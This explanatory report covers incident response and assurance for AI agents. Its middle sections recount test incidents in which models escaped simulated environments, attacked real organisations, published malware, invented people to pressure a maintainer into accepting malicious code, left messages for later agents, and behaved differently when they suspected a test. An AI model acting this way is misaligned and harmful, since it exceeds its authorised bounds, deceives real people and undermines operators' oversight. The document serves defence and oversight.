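NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they define the task or keep it under human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A control incident is identified by its source, an AI agent, whereas a cybersecurity incident is identified by its target, a system or its information.

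Suppose an outsider hides an instruction in a customer's record at the telephone company, and the agent obeys it and restores an expired line. The agencies would not treat this as primarily a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction. If the agent restores many expired lines because it has learned that grateful customers leave good ratings, the company has a control incident. Its investigators have no attacker to find, so they have to examine the agent's memory, instructions and model.

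The same event can be a control incident for an agent's operator and a cybersecurity incident for another company, as when the agent breaks into that company's database. A control incident can also have nothing to do with computer security, for example, when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine.

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If the telephone company found that restore calls had been bypassing its gate for a week, but no agent had restored an expired line, that would be a near miss, and the company could repair the gate before any harm occurred.

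Gomez (2026) cites OECD work that found that regulations and databases disagree on whether an AI incident must cause actual harm and whether near misses count. The three agencies say a control incident "may or may not affect an external party", but the NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that used the press release's definition could leave out an agent that escaped its test environment but did no damage. The agencies also want each organisation to score incidents by severity, but they leave a common scale for future work, so two companies may grade the same event differently.

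### The five stages and ten practices

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and examine evidence. 6. Limit the unwanted activity and stop it. |
| Recover | 7. Check and tighten containment before the agent resumes. |
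| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Inform the public. |

Much of the preparation is ordinary computer security, such as least privilege and a short list of permitted network addresses, but some is specific to agents. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They should state the scope of the task in the agent's instructions, use each computing environment only once, and look for places where an agent could leave notes, copies of model weights or messages for other agents. They should also decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, automate those responses, and rehearse.

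*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also want companies to have "shut down policies" for taking a model or a test offline. They caution against relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents under test.

### Four cases from Anthropic's tests

In the exercises that Anthropic examined in September 2026, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic intended the model to attack only simulated systems. Each set of instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but none specified which systems it was allowed to attack. Keeping the model within the simulation therefore depended on a closed network, and a misconfiguration left the network open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

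Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't. Operators can remove one source of pressure by giving an agent a permitted way to give up.

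Anthropic found all four cases by searching old transcripts. It disclosed three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI disclosed an escape by its own models. The search behind that report covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the group in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and found the Opus 4.6 case in it. That intrusion had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic's later, much larger search found no other case as severe. Under the agencies' definition, a run with the same misconfiguration would probably count as a near miss if the model never left its exercise.

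The company notified all affected parties and gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an outside investigation. It isolated its test environments better, added monitoring, and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that the internet they had reached was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. When it tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's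 reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

### The UK institute's test

UK AISI gave seven models a similar exercise, in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, it deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and show their full abilities. It expected them to use the internet for the exercise and leave outsiders alone. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended scope. The mistake is only part of the explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where the task was solvable.

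Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages with accounts and materials for other agents, and later agents found and used them.

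These actions began on 25 July, and the alarm about unusual network traffic came on the morning of 28 July. Staff then ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but detection had taken up to three days because no monitor covered the exercise itself.

Staff then reviewed all 122 runs. They worked with GitHub, the service that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It now requires a justification before granting internet access and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It is also auditing past tests for similar behaviour.

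### What replays can establish

To find out why an agent broke its bounds, investigators can restart it from a point in the recorded run, change what it knows, and see whether it acts differently. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK institute's most serious case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. In long runs, software regularly replaces the agent's history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the tool results, so no action reached the real internet.

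The replays included up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. By the formula for clean runs, the true rate of this behavior in that set-up is above 88% with 95% confidence. An operator therefore cannot rely on an agent's answers about a bound to check whether it will stay within that bound.

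A written ban had much more effect than the factual clarifications alone. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued its attack in 3 of 25 replays. This supports the agencies' advice to state the scope in the agent's instructions, but that rate is still far too high for instructions to replace a closed network.

The results of a replay may not apply to a different incident, even one involving the same model. In Anthropic's replays of the software package case, making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, but unambiguous evidence made it stop.

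Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, with these results:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
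| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less. They were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The results cannot show whether the newer models are better behaved or just recognise the test. Among OpenAI's models, the attack rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring either, because the model mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, and a more capable model might overcome them.

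In a replay, a model may attack more than it would in reality if it thinks its targets are simulated, or less if it thinks its conduct is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. For Opus 5.5, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% if the 300 runs were independent. That limit applies only to simulated runs like these, not to real tasks in which the model suspects nothing.

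A replay that reproduces an attack is stronger evidence than one that does not. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even if the model says its surroundings are simulated, because models sometimes wrongly believe this in real use. OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Replays are also good evidence about the effect of a particular edit, provided the edit does not make the model more likely to suspect a simulation. They are much weaker evidence that a repaired agent is safe to restart.

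### Stopping the agent and preserving evidence

Suppose the telephone company discovers on Monday that its agent has restored 60 expired lines since Friday. It has to stop the agent without destroying the record of what happened. The UK's Department for Education advises schools hit by a cyberattack to capture logs and memory contents before restarting or wiping a system. It also advises against shutting systems down immediately unless this is necessary to prevent critical harm.

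The telephone company can meet both needs by setting its gate to refuse every call from the agent and leaving the agent's program as it is. This works only if all the agent's actions pass through the gate. If the agent is attacking outsiders through another route, the operator should cut its network connection at once, even if some evidence is lost.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control and gradually stronger measures for adversarial ones. At the start of an incident, though, the operator may not know which kind it faces. Anthropic's explanation changed over about six weeks, even though full transcripts were available. The first cut-off should therefore depend on what the agent is doing rather than on a theory of why it is doing it.

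The company also has to know what will break when it stops the agent. Saul (2026), who leads incident response for customers of Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what can be isolated without disrupting the business and the consequences of doing nothing. At the telephone company, customers could still pay bills if only the restore tool were withdrawn. If the company suspected a wider fault, employees would have to take over all the agent's conversations.

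Stopping one program does not disable its credentials. Another copy of the agent, or a task it scheduled earlier, may still be able to use them. Saul therefore advises listing an agent's keys, service accounts and delegated permissions before anything goes wrong, so that staff can revoke them all. The list will not include accounts the agent created for itself, as Mythos 5 did, so investigators have to search the trace for those.

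The evidence should include the trace, the gate's log, the agent's memory, its instructions and tool settings, and the exact version of the model. Investigators need all of these to replay the incident. If the company rents its model, it should run any replays soon, because the supplier may retire that version.

### Rollback and restarting

After copying the evidence, the company can start to undo the damage. It can restore the agent's earlier instructions and a version of its memory from before Friday. It can also suspend the 60 lines again, although somebody should first decide how to treat customers who paid in good faith. Other actions cannot be undone. Kovrr, which sells software for managing cyber risk, gives the example of a public post that people have already read, and argues for requiring confirmation before any irreversible action.

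Kovrr also points out that the usual clean-up after an intrusion has nothing to remove if the agent used valid credentials and permitted tools. The operator instead has to correct the agent's permissions, instructions or model. At the telephone company, rolling back the agent's memory would not be enough if it could learn the same lesson again from the same customer ratings.

Before restarting the agent, an engineer should try the forbidden action from the agent's environment and confirm that the control blocks it. In Anthropic's exercises, one attempt to reach an outside address would probably have revealed the open connection. The engineer should also run the old trace through the monitor to see whether the monitor now raises an alarm, check that the task has a permitted solution, and search for accounts or messages that the agent left behind. In the UK test, a freshly started agent could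 still find messages from an earlier one.

These checks matter more than a good replay result, because the agent may behave well only when it recognises a test. The company can then restart the agent with fewer permissions and restore the rest as evidence accumulates. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

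### How this differs from NIST SP 800-61r3

The 2012 version of NIST's guidance on computer security incidents, Special Publication 800-61, describes four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. According to RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), revision 3 replaced it in April 2025 and follows the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

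The October guidance builds on revision 3 and refers to the framework throughout. The guidance's preparation stage combines the framework's first three functions, and its next three stages correspond to the remaining functions. The guidance makes reporting a separate stage, while the framework includes communication in response and recovery.

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) explains that revision 3 covers cybersecurity incidents, in which an AI system can be the victim or target. The revision therefore suits a case in which somebody steals the telephone agent's credentials. When the agent itself misuses valid credentials, responders can work in the same order, with the main difference that they will not find an intruder to expel.

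It can also be unclear who should respond. Anthropic's cases involved the model developer, the partner that built the exercises and the companies whose systems the models entered. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work both updating SP 800-61 and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### What affected third parties receive

The agencies' guidance takes victims into account, although Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticised it in December 2026 for leaving them dangerously exposed. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, separately from notifying government and informing the public. Under practice 2, organisations should also open a channel through which outsiders can report control incidents. Industry definitions can be narrower. The Frontier Model Forum's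 *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines reporting as formal notice to a government body and sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Neither definition specifically covers telling the company whose data an agent took.

The criticism is still partly justified, because the guidance is voluntary and victims cannot use it to demand anything. Victims also cannot be notified until someone detects the intrusion. Anthropic and the UK institute both contacted the people affected, but Anthropic could not tell anyone about the January intrusion before August. Services Australia learned after 84 days that an OpenAI agent had accessed its files. According to Johnson, many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If so, most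 of the affected organisations have probably not been told.

Companies can prepare for being the victim of such a breach. SANS, which trains security staff, asks them whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what obligations they have to their customers. The operator may have a step-by-step record of the attack, which a criminal would never provide, so a victim should ask for the parts that involve its systems. The operator will have to remove other people's data first. In the UK case, the institute and Anthropic let only a few researchers see the unredacted transcripts.

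## Keeping the safety argument current

Before the telephone company restarts its agent after an incident, it should be able to explain why it expects the agent to stay within its bounds this time. The assurance case sets out that explanation as a structured argument, which engineers call a safety case when the claim is about safety. Safety cases began in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older approach of following fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

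### A small case for the telephone agent

The company's top claim might be that the agent deals properly with customers whose contracts have ended. That is too vague to test, so the company splits it in two. The first claim is that the agent never restores an expired line. This claim depends on the routing, the gate rule and the records. The second is that the agent rarely promises these customers that their service will return.

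| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: every restore call passes through the gate | An audit of the agent's permissions, and a red-team exercise in which the same model failed to find another route | Nobody has added a tool since the audit |
| Gate rule: the gate refuses the call if the record shows an ended contract | A machine-checked proof about the gate's code | The company runs the same code that it proved correct |
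| Records: the contract date is correct when the call takes effect | A comparison of 500 records with the signed contracts every morning | The records stay correct for the rest of the day |
| Promises: the agent makes a false promise to fewer than 1% of these customers | 300 different test conversations in which human readers found no false promise | The test customers resemble real ones |

Suppose an engineer points out that when a customer cancels a contract at nine in the morning, the record still lists it as running until an overnight update. At noon the gate would therefore allow the restoration. The morning comparison would never reveal this, because it takes place just after the update. The routing and gate-rule claims are still true, but the company can no longer claim that the agent never restores an expired line.

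A doubt of this kind is called a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to believe the opposite. The overnight update is an undercutting defeater. A log entry showing that the agent had restored a cancelled line at noon would be a rebutting one.

Under the method applied in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), somebody must defeat the doubt, mitigate it or accept it as a residual risk. The company could defeat the doubt by showing that cancellations reach the record within seconds, or mitigate it by having the gate also check the queue of pending cancellations. Otherwise, the company has to narrow the claim to exclude contracts cancelled that day, and somebody has to accept the remaining risk.

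### Giving evidence a version and an expiry date

Traditional safety cases largely stay valid until the next design change or certification cycle. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system's owner often cannot freeze the assured configuration, because another company maintains the model. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) therefore recommends a versioned argument that names an owner and the conditions that would invalidate it. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and the developer must prepare a new case once that allowance runs out.

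Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register that applies this to each item of evidence. An entry records the versions of the model, instructions, tools and other components in the test, the conditions tested, the date, the owner and a date for review. It also rates the evidence's dependence on each component as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the size of the change and the strength of the dependence determine what happens to the evidence:

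| Result for the evidence | Changes that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Invalid | A major change to a critical component |
| Retest | A minor change to a critical component, or a major change to a relevant one |
| Review | A patch to a critical component, a minor change to a relevant one, or a major change to a peripheral one |
| No effect | A patch to a relevant component, or a patch or minor change to a peripheral one |

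"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the agent's existing permissions until a deadline, but cannot justify new ones. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and whoever authorised the agent must reconsider that decision. An authorisation must not outlast the evidence it depends on. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest.

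### A model update at the telephone company

Suppose the supplier retires the agent's model and the company switches to its successor, treating the switch as a major change. The gate-rule claim still holds because the proof about the gate's code does not depend on the model, and the records claim still holds for the same reason. The permission audit behind the routing claim also remains valid, but the old model's failure to find a way around the gate in the red-team exercise is weak evidence about a more capable successor. The company therefore has to repeat the exercise with the new model by a deadline.

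The evidence about promises depends critically on the model, so it becomes invalid when the model changes. The company no longer has grounds for its 1% limit, even though nobody has seen the new model make a false promise. If the company has dealt with the overnight update, it can still provisionally claim that the agent never restores an expired line. The top claim is unsupported until the company reruns the 300 conversations.

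In the meantime, the company could keep the old model for as long as the supplier allows, or use the new one only for customers whose contracts are still running. Simulated customers would save time. If 7% of callers had expired contracts, as in the telecom runs that Huang examined, collecting 300 live conversations with such callers would take about 4,300 calls.

A new records system would invalidate the comparison of records and could break the gate's proof if the contract date moved to another field. The company would also have to retest the conversations, because the agent reads the same records before it answers. It can limit this work by relying on the gate for its most serious bounds, because the gate's code need not change as often as models do.

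Even improving an agent can make the evidence about it out of date. Huang treats the telecom agent with a gate as a different deployment from the agent without one. When Huang replayed the recorded runs, the gate rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. But a replay doesn't show what the agent would have done after each rejection, so the old runs provide no evidence about how the gated agent would follow the other 19 rules.

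Such an analysis is only as reliable as the declared dependencies. Srivastava gives the invented example of a refund agent with a server-side check that should reject oversized refunds whatever the model writes. The example still lists the model as a critical dependency of the evidence for that check, so a major model update invalidates that evidence. Repeating the test is unnecessary if the check really ignores the model's text, but justified if a new model might phrase its calls in a way the check handles badly. The table doesn't show which is the case, so an engineer has to examine the check.

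Srivastava states that nobody has validated the register in practice, and it does not handle a long series of small patches that add up to a major change. Selective retesting is an old idea, as *SCAFFOLD* (2026) acknowledges in a similar proposal for agents' reusable skills. It is still unclear whether the method saves enough work to justify the record-keeping.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) takes a stricter approach. The agent is suspended as soon as its model version changes and returns only after passing a full revalidation, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. This avoids mistakes about dependencies, but the telephone company's employees would have to answer every call in the meantime. Both approaches also require someone to notice the change, which suppliers do not always announce.

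In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) suggests measuring "invalidation latency", the time a company takes to recognise that old evidence no longer applies. An auditor could change a tool's permissions or the agent's instructions in a test copy, then time how long the company takes to mark the affected claims. This would directly test whether the company keeps its safety argument current, which an auditor cannot tell from a neatly completed register.

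### Regenerating the argument from formal models

Software can do some of this upkeep. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that covers a system's design, operation and later changes. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot must follow a fixed route and avoid forbidden zones. It slows down when radiation passes one threshold, stops and waits for retrieval at a higher one, and ends its mission if the battery runs low.

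Two verification tools, RoboChart and PRISM, model the robot. RoboChart describes the control logic as a set of states, and a checker called FDR4 examines every state the model can reach. FDR4 confirmed, for example, that the safety controller can never get stuck. PRISM calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves a file of PRISM properties, a plugin reruns the calculations and rebuilds the matching part of the assurance case, with one sub-claim for each property. Engineers still have to link the RoboChart results to the assurance case by hand.

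Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design stage of their framework. In the planned operating stage, monitors would reopen a claim when live data contradicted an assumption or when a confidence score fell below a threshold such as 0.95. After later changes, the framework would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would renew the evidence according to its cost and importance to safety.

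The confidence scores may be the weakest part of this plan. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any method of calculating such scores gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually support their method with a single example in which it produces a plausible answer.

Automatic regeneration can also carry a mistaken formula into the argument. One of the robot's properties is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower "Caution" mode. The formula is

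P ≥ 1 [ F (radiation = warning and mode = Caution) ]

This property requires that the robot be certain to eventually reach a state with both warning-level radiation and Caution mode. A robot that ignored the first warning and slowed down at the second would satisfy it. The plugin would correctly report that the property held, but a reader who relied on the description would believe that a stronger property held.

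The telephone company can't automatically regenerate most of the safety case for an agent built on a language model, because it has no formal model to work from. But the agent's gate is ordinary software, so the company could rerun the gate's proof after every code change and automatically update the sub-claim that the proof supports.

### Readiness checks for agents made by staff

Lawyers, buyers and other staff now build agents with tools that need little or no programming, and few of them are likely to write an assurance case. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes one such agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When asked, nobody knew how the company would find out if the agent stopped working properly.

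Levy and Berger propose scheduled checks that do not require the agent's creator to be an engineer. The company lists everything the agent depends on and writes a "readiness contract", the minimum conditions for using it. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, the contract requires that:

- the source documents are reachable
- sample searches return current material
- the tools respond with the expected fields
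- the output has the right structure
- the agent has an owner and someone to whom problems can be escalated

Software tests these conditions regularly and after relevant changes, then sends any failure to the owner with a suggested repair.

The prototype, a customised version of ChatGPT, gave the expected finding in all six scenarios that Levy and Berger wrote for it. In two of these, the expected finding was that the available evidence could not confirm the agent's condition. The test does not show how many real failures the method would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. The prototype also needs a separate scheduler to run by itself.

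The proposal mostly covers whether an agent can still do its job, and leaves out whether it does anything harmful. None of its nine classes of failure covers attacks or forbidden actions. The permission check confirms that the agent still has the access it needs, but does not detect excess access. A telephone agent that restored every expired line could pass if its tools responded and its output had the right format. One check compares the agent's answers to sample requests with the expected results. A careful owner could include a sample request from a customer with an expired contract, but the proposal does not require this.

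### Arguments written to persuade

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and may look for evidence that supports a decision they have already made. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

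Independent reviewers may not correct confirmation bias in a safety case. In a mailing-list thread headed *NYTimes*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the case, and that fixed rules based on past experience work better. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible, though they reject some others, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

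Leveson's alternative is harder to apply to agents because there is little past experience on which to base the rules. It does suit some narrow bounds, such as a rule that every payment must pass through a gate, which needs no elaborate argument. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

The main reply to the objection is to have someone argue the other side. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for searching systematically for defeaters and recording how the authors answered each one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes going further, with counterclaims and whole counter-cases. At the telephone company, an outsider might have to write the strongest possible case that the agent will restore an expired line next month. That person would have good reason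 to ask when cancellations reach the database, which the agent's developers might never ask.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that some recorded doubts, which it calls "confidence-inflating" defeaters, can make a safety argument look more thoroughly tested than it is. It proposes recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it, its possible impact and the reason for any dismissal. A later reviewer can then reopen a doubt if its dismissal depended on conditions that have since changed.

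Deciding how much doubt is acceptable still requires judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses the example of a claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day. It assumes for the example that the remaining doubt is minor, and its method allows the assessor to ignore minor doubt when weighing the evidence. The method gives no threshold for how strong the evidence must be, so the company should set one before it sees the results.

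### Counting the same evidence twice

Several items of evidence can look independent when they all rest on one source. Suppose the telephone company uses a language model to score conversations, trains a monitor on those scores, and finds that both detect very few false promises. If the scoring model misses a vague promise such as "you should be fine by tonight", the monitor has probably learned to miss it too. Huang counts sources that share labels as one source, and requires each evidence record to include the origin of the evidence.

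Repeated runs of one task can inflate the evidence in the same way. In Huang's telecom data, the agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call in a message. The upper limit on the violation rate is 0.66% if all 456 runs count as independent, but 2.6% if each of the 114 tasks counts only once.

An assurance case also has to add up the risks of its parts. Suppose tests show, with 95% confidence for each of three bounds, that an agent violates that bound in at most 1% of runs. The company can then claim only with 85% confidence that the agent violates at least one of the three in no more than 3% of runs. Huang's proof of this rule does not assume that the violations or the tests are independent. Quoting the three limits separately would make the agent look safer than the evidence shows.

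### When AI writes the evidence and reviews it

Companies have good reason to automate this work, because an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. But Dykstra warns that an agent is vouching for itself if it writes a software change, generates the tests, summarises the results and certifies that they are sufficient.

Dykstra recommends checking the agent's work with tests that the agent did not write and cannot edit, and keeping the approval rules and logs out of its control. As with monitors, a second model adds less as a check if it has the same instructions, tools and data as the agent. For the telephone company, this means the agent's model should not write the 300 test conversations, and people should score at least some of them.

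Models can help by suggesting doubts. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 doubts that a model generated for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. A person can check such a suggestion, and a bad one wastes only the time spent reading it.

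Asking a model to judge a whole assurance case is riskier. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) collected 960 reviews of four published cases from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models' average ratings were all near the middle of a five-point scale, but their individual ratings hardly agreed. Agreement ranged from about −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

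Some reviews contained invented flaws. In the case for a drug-infusion pump, two claims shared the label G3, and Gemini's review wrongly listed both as lacking evidence when only one did. The models also flagged unfinished claims inconsistently. With step-by-step instructions, DeepSeek-R1's advice on labels and structure was fairly useful, scoring between 1.5 and 2 on a scale where 1 is best. Its advice on whether the evidence supported the argument was less useful, scoring around 3. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to check and refine the reviews.

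These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. One of the study's authors rated all the reviews, and there was no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so the study cannot show what share of serious flaws a model finds. A company would most need to know that share before relying on a model. It could measure this on its own case by planting flaws, such as a test result from a retired model or a missing assumption about the records, and counting how many the reviewer catches. Human reviewers should take the same test, since confirmation bias affects them too.

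## Standards, certification and outside audit

Few of the telephone company's customers will read its assurance case, and even fewer could judge it. They rely instead on a certificate or report from an outside auditor who has examined the company. Suppliers with similar badges on their websites may have passed very different examinations, so a buyer needs to know what the auditor examined.

### What an auditor can vouch for

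An auditor can vouch for how a company manages risk, how it designed its controls, how those controls worked over a period, or how well a product withstood tests. Computer security has an established example of each.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for how a company manages information security. It requires the company to identify its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility and check its own work. An accredited certification body audits the company, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and returns every year for a smaller audit. At the telephone company, the auditor would want to see a procedure for deciding who may change the gate's rules, but would not try to get a forbidden restoration past the gate.

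In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses particular controls at a service provider against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose two engineers must approve every change to the gate. For a Type I report, the accountant would read the procedure and see how the software enforces it. For a Type II report, the accountant would also check a sample of the period's changes for both approvals.

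Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, applies to products. The maker states what the product protects and against whom. A licensed laboratory then examines the design and attacks the product, more thoroughly at higher levels of assurance, and a government scheme certifies that version in a stated configuration. A certificate's value depends heavily on the stated conditions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at a fairly high level in 2002, but against requirements written for a well-managed network whose users were not hostile. Customers on the open internet still had to install security patches regularly.

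FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, comes closest to continuous assurance. Under its established process, an outside assessor tests a service's controls at the start and then every year. In between, the provider scans for weaknesses, reports to its government customers every month, and seeks approval for significant changes. Federal agencies can go further with "ongoing authorization", in which an official regularly uses current evidence to decide whether to keep accepting a system's risk, instead of reviewing a complete file every three years. The official can withdraw the authorization at any time, unlike the irrevocable certificate in Singh's proof.

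### The instruments for agents

Six instruments now cover agents or the companies that run them. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI, as ISO/IEC 27001 is for managing information security. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), offers AIUC-1, a commercial certificate for individual agents. NIST has a standards programme for agents and a separate project on security controls. The Australian government has set requirements for its own agencies, and the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems.

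| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Subject of the assessment | Assessor and interval | Trigger for reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023; voluntary | The company's system for managing AI | Accredited certification body; yearly audits within a three-year certificate | Expiry, or a major change to the management system |
| AIUC-1 | Launched in 2025; voluntary | A chosen agent and the controls around it | AIUC attacks the agent every quarter; an auditor reviews the controls every year | The calendar; the company itself must test changes that need formal review |
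| NIST's agent standards programme | Launched in February 2026; voluntary guidelines planned | None yet | None | None |
| NIST's control overlays for agents | Proposed | Security controls for one agent or several | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Australia's agentic AI addendum | Published; for government agencies | Behaviour, tools, environment and memory | The agency; "periodic", with no set interval | No specific event in the statement on evaluation |
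| EU AI Act monitoring duties | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | A high-risk system's performance in use | The provider, throughout the system's life | A substantial modification |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate supports the same kind of conclusion as one for ISO/IEC 27001. To get one, the telephone company would need a process for assessing its agent's risks and somebody responsible for them, but the certificate would not show that the agent keeps to the contract rule. The certificate also remains valid if the company replaces the agent's model, which it will normally have to do within the certificate's three-year term because suppliers retire versions sooner than that.

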